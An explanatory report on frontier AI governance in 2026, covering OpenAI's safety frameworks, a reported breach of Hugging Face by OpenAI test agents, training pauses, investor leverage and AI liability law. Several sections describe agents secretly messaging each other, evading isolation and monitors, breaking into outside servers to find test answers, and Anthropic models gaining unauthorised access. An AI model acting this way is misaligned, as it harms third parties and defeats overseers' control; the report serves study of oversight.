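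In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain compared it with the Preparedness Framework, which stayed in force, and found the new framework narrower in four ways.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model with critical capabilities | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
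| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal safety advisers | They assess thresholds and safeguards | No such responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the narrower rules, but breaking the stricter ones mainly risks its reputation. A company lawyer would probably recommend this arrangement, because promising more than the law demands in a compliance document only creates liability. But it means OpenAI promised less where others could punish it for breaking its promises. Two months later, its models attacked another company during an internal test, a kind of use that the narrower framework largely leaves out.

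### A fault that users could see

Public pressure works much faster when the public can see the problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and agreeing with whatever they told it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI promised to treat such faults as a reason to block future releases.

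The withdrawal is a level 4 effect because OpenAI reversed a release within days. The reversal did not require a board, court or safety framework. Millions of people could test the complaint themselves, and OpenAI could fix the fault with little loss by restoring the previous version.

But customers do not always push companies towards caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users demanded the old model back, partly because they missed its warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Customers can punish a company for a product they dislike, but they have little reason to punish it for risks to strangers and no way to notice faults in its internal tests.

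### The Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, began during such a test, in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran many agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. It had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

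The agents had been getting round these limits for weeks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, during training, one of them left a message for others on an internal service. Later that month a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who later handled the problem did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests, and within days the agents were communicating again.

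The main attack took place over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private files, looking for answers to the test. Most of the tasks they discussed came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they kept going partly because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade their work. The attack did not improve their scores.

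Hugging Face detected the intruder, reported it to the police and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out about the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

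OpenAI had tools that might have prevented this. It already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests, where it had deliberately weakened other safeguards. It says its newer monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers therefore have an outside account of the attack but depend largely on OpenAI for what its staff knew in May and June, when they could still have prevented it. OpenAI does disclose the missed warnings and concedes that they should have led to an earlier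 response.

### One rule from evaluation to release

While investigating the attack, OpenAI was testing Astra, a new model that had played no part in it. Astra became the first real test of the Preparedness Framework's strictest level, "critical". A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

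On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised stricter security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, while work that met them continued.

OpenAI then looked for firmer evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown weaknesses in both. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the critical threshold.

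The Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to stop developing a critical model. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for such models before any model reached that level, but it had not done so, and Not For Private Gain criticises it for improvising them instead. OpenAI could reply that the rule did not yet apply in August, when it only suspected that Astra was critical, and that it had the safeguards it needed by September. But OpenAI itself had tested the model, written the new requirements and decided that it met them.

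Astra's safeguards were substantial, though the framework had set no figure for Astra to meet. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prohibited cyber requests that testers had disguised, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had further filters to catch some of the requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 per cent of the trials and Astra never did.

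OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and that it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers instructed it to. Monitoring was OpenAI's main new protection against a repeat of what happened in July, so that protection was less reliable for the more capable model.

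The framework still had an effect. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, promptly announced that Astra might have crossed it, and delayed parts of the model's development. This is level 3, although the attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to tell how much of the delay the rule caused. Critical ratings soon became less exceptional. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, and rated both as critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

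### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI described its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The table lists the main stoppages that OpenAI and Anthropic announced.

| What the company held back | When | Reason it gave | When it resumed |
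|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July breach; announced 18 August | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring | After two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Announced 18 August | To gather more evidence that models behaved as intended | 28 August |
| OpenAI: work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August | Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | In stages; release on 3 September |
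| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | To improve security and alignment | After several weeks |
| OpenAI: training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | From 20 September | A research model had gained limited internet access | 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | Not released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

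None of these pauses stopped a whole company. OpenAI kept developing products for its customers in August, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported, though on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It also reported large costs and delays to its research. Its monitoring now uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. After the most serious kind of alarm, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on 27 June might have had to stop the test.

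### What drove each decision

The July attack is the best explanation for the two-week pause. OpenAI stopped the affected work immediately after discovering what its models had done, and most of the changes it made were repairs to the systems that had failed. OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Astra did give it a separate reason. But its staff had known of similar behaviour since May without stopping the training, and they acted only after a victim had made the consequences public.

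The framework had more influence on the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI announced them the day after concluding that the model might have reached the critical level, which it had defined in advance. It might have acted more slowly if the breach had not recently shown what a less capable model could do. The longer delay to OpenAI's largest training run probably had both causes, since the company wanted better security and more evidence about how its models behaved.

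Staff probably influenced OpenAI's decision to pause too, though the evidence is mostly opinion. Several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left the company. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. He also expected market pressure to influence how long the company would hold back. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. A delay before a share sale costs a company revenue, but a second attack on an outside company could cost it far more, so commercial interest may have favoured a short pause.

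Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. On 14 August it maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. But on 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted some evaluations and training environments. The two statements may be compatible, because the second concerned particular activities rather than whole models. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause six months earlier, so the halt suggests that a serious incident can matter more than a written promise.

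OpenAI's second pause is the best evidence that the events of July changed its behaviour. In June, its staff had seen agents getting round their limits and let the test continue. In September, one research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped nearly all comparable work with its most capable models for 11 days, without an outside company first announcing an attack. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its own systems. They found several ways out, which the company then closed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

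Political pressure may have contributed in September, but it was mixed. State attorneys general were investigating the July breach, and Alabama's had sent OpenAI a subpoena. President Trump, however, rejected stronger rules for AI. No published evidence shows that an official asked OpenAI to pause, and the White House said the company had voluntarily told it about the delay to Astra in August. Fear of regulation is therefore a plausible motive, but there is less evidence for it than for fear of another breach.

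Commercial interest is hardest to separate from safety in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for reporting what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It persisted with difficult tasks better than earlier models, but persistence also makes a model more likely to overstep its limits. Business customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions, so shelving it protected OpenAI's product as well as the public. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so it still had a new model to sell.

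Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before technology executives met Trump in Washington. OpenAI may have wanted to appear responsible at that meeting, but the Wall Street Journal broke the story, which makes it less likely that the company planned the timing. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, had any part in the decision. Because OpenAI released a successor within weeks, the case fits level 3 better than level 4.

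### Amodei's proposal and outside evaluators

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development and appeared on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. It proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would match that commitment.

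Critics object that American companies would lose ground to China if they slowed down. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers use, dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, thinks companies should manage the risks themselves. Competitors that agree to slow down can also face an antitrust suit, and one is already under way. A single company can admit evaluators without such an agreement, which may be why this part of the proposal attracted pledges first.

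Embedded evaluators would address the main weakness of published promises by making outsiders more likely to notice a broken one. A review by METR and Redwood Research gives some idea of what they could achieve. In October the two disclosed that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

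The pledges count as level 1 until evaluators are at work under terms that outsiders can read. If those terms let a company choose which weeks the evaluators examine, as OpenAI did after the July attack, they may never see the warnings that its staff ignored. The evaluators would also need the right to publish a finding that the company disputes, and to return later to check whether it has fixed the problem.

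## Investors and their tolerance of risk

A pause costs a developer money, and developers that spend more than they earn rely on investors to cover the difference. Investors could therefore insist on caution before they provide funding. But they have used this power mostly to make OpenAI more like an ordinary company, and no published funding term made money depend on a specific safety measure. They also kept investing through the breaches and pauses of 2026, so neither seems to have deterred them.

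### What investors can do

Investors can refuse to fund a company, or attach conditions to their money. Once they own shares, they may be able to vote, to sell, or to sue if the company misled them. No frontier developer gives them all of these options in full.

| Developer | Need for outside money | Votes | Selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The nonprofit appoints the directors | Private sales only |
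| Anthropic | High until its listing, lower since | The founders control most votes, and a trust elects most directors | On Nasdaq since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Low, because Alphabet is very profitable | Alphabet's founders hold a majority | Alphabet's shares trade publicly |
| Meta | Low, for the same reason | Zuckerberg holds a majority | Shares trade publicly |
| xAI | High, though SpaceX now funds it | Musk controls SpaceX | SpaceX's shares have traded publicly since June 2026 |

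Withholding money gives investors the most leverage over OpenAI, which took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Investors have less leverage over Alphabet and Meta, which can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits.

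Large technology companies own minority stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, as Mowshowitz explains, and seven industrial partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of such shares alongside Anthropic's listing, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. These investors have more influence as business partners than as shareholders. Sales through big technology companies brought in 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, and some of the same companies rent it computers. But those companies earn more from renting out computers when Anthropic trains more, so they have little reason to ask it to slow down.

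Investors can sometimes change a company's decisions even when they cannot outvote its founder. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. That October the investment firm Altimeter published a letter asking Mark Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by a fifth. Meta dismissed 11,000 people two weeks later and another 10,000 the following year. Zuckerberg could have ignored the letter, but the low share price made it harder to pay and keep staff. Investors wanted lower costs, which would raise the value of their shares, whereas longer safety testing would usually raise costs and lower the share price, at least in the short run.

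### The conditions investors set

The best-known investor conditions concerned OpenAI's corporate form. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into the company at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

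OpenAI restructured that October and removed the caps on investors' returns, so the conditions contributed to an effect at level 2. They pushed OpenAI away from the arrangement it had designed to keep profit secondary. They may also have unintentionally helped the attorneys general. A delay beyond 31 December could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, so it had good reason to accept the officials' terms rather than fight them in court.

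OpenAI also set conditions for its investors. Reuters reported that in 2024 it asked them not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. An investor who agreed could no longer put pressure on OpenAI by backing a more cautious rival.

The closest thing to a safety condition is in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. The two companies had a joint board meant to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft, the investor, had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. Under the companies' 2025 agreement, Microsoft may keep using OpenAI's technology even after OpenAI develops artificial general intelligence, "with appropriate safety guardrails".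 The published summary does not define these guardrails, which apply to Microsoft's use of the technology rather than to OpenAI's training.

Investors held back money in late 2026. OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes investors' caution to a fall in AI shares, worries about spending on data centres, and possible new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. Neither article mentions an investor asking for a safety measure, but most investment contracts are private, so investors could have asked for one without outsiders knowing.

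### Does OpenAI's price reflect its risks?

The table sets OpenAI's valuations beside safety events from the same period.

| Date | Valuation | Safety events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About $86 billion, in a planned sale of staff shares | The board dismissed Altman |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | The leaders of Superalignment had resigned in May |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | In April OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework and withdrew an update to GPT-4o |
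| October 2025 | $500 billion, in a sale of staff shares | The attorneys general had written in September about suicides linked to ChatGPT |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI's agents began evading their limits in May |
| September 2026 | $1.4 trillion, reportedly sought | The Hugging Face attack in July, then two pauses in training |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and California sued over the July attack |

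News reports in February 2026 also gave a figure of $730 billion, which excluded the money investors were about to put in. Adding the $122 billion they invested gives $852 billion, so the difference between the two figures does not mean that investors had become more optimistic.

OpenAI's valuation rose by 47 per cent, to $1.25 trillion, between March and November 2026, although its models attacked another company during that period. The rise doesn't prove that investors ignored the attack, because OpenAI's business also grew, with revenue up by about half in the third quarter alone. Without the attack, investors might have valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or at the same $1.25 trillion.

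The ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its revenue has fallen, but not necessarily because investors have become more worried about safety. The Information put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $1.6 billion at the end of 2023, when investors valued the company at roughly 54 times that amount. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would have revenue of $40 billion a year, and a valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 31 times that. Investors normally pay a lower multiple for a larger company because it has less room to grow, and OpenAI's losses had also increased.

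Anthropic's experience makes a purely safety-related explanation less likely. Its expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in October, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, while its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 to 45 per cent. The two companies had different safety records and different customers, yet the valuations investors discussed fell for both. The events of July may still have caused some of that fall, if investors expected stricter laws as a result.

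Economists usually separate such causes with an event study. They take news that surprised the market, measure how a share moved over a short period around it, and subtract the movement they would have expected without the news. If a share falls 3 per cent on a day when similar shares fall 1 per cent, the abnormal return is minus 2 per cent. The method requires a share that trades continuously, a precise time for the news, a suitable comparison, and no other important news at the same time. It also requires several events, because any share can move 2 per cent for no obvious reason. OpenAI's private valuations meet almost none of these requirements, since investors negotiate them over weeks and may know about a problem before the public does.

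OpenAI's board announced Sam Altman's dismissal about half an hour before the market closed on Friday 17 November 2023. Microsoft's shares finished the day down 1.7 per cent while the S&P 500 rose 0.1 per cent, so they did about 1.8 percentage points worse than the index. On Monday, after Microsoft had said it would hire Altman, its shares rose 2.1 per cent and the index rose 0.7 per cent, which recovered most of the loss relative to the market.

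Friday's fall took about $47 billion off Microsoft's value. At the time, press reports put its share of OpenAI's future profits at up to 49 per cent, worth perhaps $42 billion if OpenAI was worth $86 billion. Investors can't have expected that entire interest to become worthless within half an hour. They probably feared for Microsoft's own AI products too, and some of the fall may have been due to chance. In any case, they were reacting to the loss of a chief executive, so the fall isn't evidence of how likely they thought a dangerous model was.

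Even a perfect event study would not detect the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz observes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if all goes well, and there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody survives. An investor who sells the share for $200 in cash has not protected herself, because the cash will be worthless in the same disaster. She therefore has no financial reason to accept less than $200, so a high share price is no evidence that extinction is unlikely. Markets can in principle price a smaller catastrophe, in which the company might face ruinous lawsuits while other investments kept their value.

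### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are advisory, so the board may ignore a proposal even if a majority votes for it. The proposals below are among the first on AI at the large technology companies.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on AI and misinformation | About 21% |
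| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee to oversee AI | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data for training AI | About 36% |

None of the proposals passed, and none is known to have changed what a company trained or released. The result at Meta understates the discontent among ordinary shareholders, because Zuckerberg held about 61 per cent of the votes. The proposal there received 17 per cent of the total. If all the other shareholders voted, that was more than two fifths of the votes outside his control.

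Founder control does not explain the results at Microsoft, where nobody holds a majority. Large investment funds often decide shareholder votes, and many rarely support proposals on social issues. Vanguard, one of the largest shareholders in all four companies, backed no environmental or social proposal at an American company in the 2024 proxy season.

Even taken together, the proposals asked only for two kinds of report to shareholders and a committee, which is level 1 or 2. A proposal to delay a particular model would probably never reach a vote, because the SEC, the federal investment regulator, lets companies exclude proposals about ordinary business. In November 2025 the SEC also announced that for the next season it would stop reviewing most decisions to exclude proposals, which gave companies more freedom to exclude them.

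### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the SEC. It may not sell any until the statement takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and made the filing public on 26 October.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 filing to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Many of the risks Anthropic listed concern ordinary matters such as chip supplies and competition. But it also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that some of its own staff share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include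 human extinction*).

The passages about how Anthropic works are more useful to outsiders. Its models write much of its code and carry out some of its safety research, so a model with harmful aims could undermine the work meant to detect those aims. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline as a result". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the company conceded it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may get them wrong.

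Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator rights, collected more login details, changed settings and accessed a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to avoid oversight.

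Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger. He points out that it mentions extinction only briefly and that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, though it will admit outside evaluators. Press coverage that counted pages or quoted the most alarming phrases could easily miss these points.

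Securities law makes these statements more reliable than a company's blog posts. If a registration statement contains a materially false or misleading claim, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. If Anthropic had hidden a serious escape by one of its models, and the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60 when the truth came out, a buyer could claim up to $23 a share.

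Companies can also face legal action for describing a past event as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for warning of possible security failures without mentioning a flaw its staff had already found. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic's lawyers would have known of such cases, which may explain why the prospectus describes actual breaches as well as hypothetical ones.

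But this law protects people from buying shares on false information, not from the product, so a company that accurately describes a reckless plan has met its duty to investors. A hospital that lost its records in an attack by one of Anthropic's models would have no claim under this law, even if the shareholders did. The SEC also requires listed companies to report cyber incidents within four business days of judging them material. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so an attack on another company's servers, like the one on Hugging Face, might not qualify.

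Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, which supports the worry that a developer could be judgment-proof. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million against AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources believed the figure was lower. OpenAI had also discussed insuring itself by setting aside money from investors.

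None of these warnings stopped the listing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* reports that Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, but strong demand raised the price to $83. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors had just over three weeks to read about the risks before they bought. The prospectus counts as level 1 because it produced disclosure but no known change in training or release.

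### Scrutiny and pressure for speed

Supporters of public listings argue that they force companies to be open. In an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management called the required transparency one of the great things about American capital markets. Anthropic's listing partly supports this view, because the company had to publish its charter and the agreement that governs its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders can therefore check who elects the directors and who can overrule the trustees. OpenAI, which has not listed, still keeps secret the contract and resolution that define its safety committee's powers. Quarterly accounts will also show how much Anthropic earns and spends, which makes it easier to judge whether the company could afford a delay.

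Critics fear that shareholders will punish delays. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so holding back a new model could quickly reduce sales. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said the problem is that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology's capabilities could outpace safety.

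Sharma (2026) proposes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that, before approving a launch, the board should ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost and make sure the company could bear it. Anthropic probably could. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and the listing and the sale to industrial partners were to add roughly $105 billion. Mowshowitz cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that the company must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years. Spread evenly, that is $11 billion to $16 billion a quarter. A single delay would not threaten Anthropic's survival, although a falling share price could lead staff to leave and make its next round of funding more expensive.

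Sam Altman cited shareholder pressure as a reason to keep OpenAI private for longer. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that he called 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" given the safety problems. According to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*, he later said that investors' short-term expectations might conflict with slowdowns for safety, but also that OpenAI would not stop developing frontier models. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. It was losing more money than Anthropic, and a delay let it see how the market received its competitor first. Staying private also let OpenAI avoid the disclosure that Anthropic had to make, and it still raised billions of dollars from professional investors.

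Events in 2026 suggest that investors may tolerate more caution than executives expect. OpenAI paused training twice and moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, as Greg Brockman said in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, yet it raised money at a much higher valuation than in March. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price two months after its chief executive called for slower development. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and revenue at both companies kept growing. Investors have not yet had to accept a delay that let a rival take a lasting lead.

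On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Founder control makes that promise easier to keep, because shareholders cannot vote him out over a disappointing quarter, but it also leaves them little recourse if he breaks it. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the case. Only about 5 per cent of the company was sold in the listing, so even someone who bought all of those shares might not have had enough votes to sue.

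## Lawsuits and unresolved liability

If Anthropic hides a serious accident from its shareholders, the shareholders can sue under securities law. The people hurt in the accident need other legal grounds, usually negligence or product liability, and courts are still working out how those apply to AI. Bereaved families, state attorneys general and campaign groups have sued frontier developers since 2024. The suits have cost the companies money and probably led them to change how their chatbots treat teenagers. No court is publicly known to have held a frontier developer liable for a death or ordered one to stop training a model.

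### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. If a model destroyed a hospital's records, the hospital would have to show that a careful developer would have taken some precaution, such as keeping the model off the internet, and that this would have saved the records. Courts can consult professional standards for doctors and engineers, but few exist for AI developers. A company's own safety framework can help show which precautions it considered reasonable, although breaking it does not automatically prove negligence.

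Product liability is often called strict because the claimant has to prove that a defect in the product injured her, but not that the company was careless. The defect can be a manufacturing flaw, a flawed design, or a failure to warn. California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of a teenager who killed himself make this argument about ChatGPT in *Raine v. OpenAI*. A product fails the second test if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. Once the claimant has shown that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater.

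The second test often depends on whether the company could have chosen a safer design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes one such argument, made by the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has a lower priority. Wan's parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a hard limit and chose not to use one where a life was at stake. OpenAI could answer that a ban on medical advice would also block much useful help. The court has not yet tested the family's allegations.

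### What is unsettled about AI

It is unclear whether a chatbot is legally a product, because the law has long distinguished between objects and ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia. The court reasoned that the printed book was a product but the information in it was not. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them much like instruments. ChatGPT resembles the encyclopedia when it explains a fact, but it is more like a chart when someone follows its instructions step by step.

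The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, but on 21 May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claim on that ground, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) connects this reasoning to earlier court cases about the design of social media platforms.

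*Garcia* does not bind other courts, and OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product, describing it as a service (The National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that the company told a federal court in Florida in October 2026 that ChatGPT could not be considered a product, let alone a defective one. If OpenAI is right, claimants can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless.

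Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it is hard to treat them as another person's words, and two of the law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A developer might still claim protection when an answer closely repeats somebody's website. Developers could also argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's answers. The judge in *Garcia* declined to accept that defence at that early stage, so developers could raise it again in other cases.

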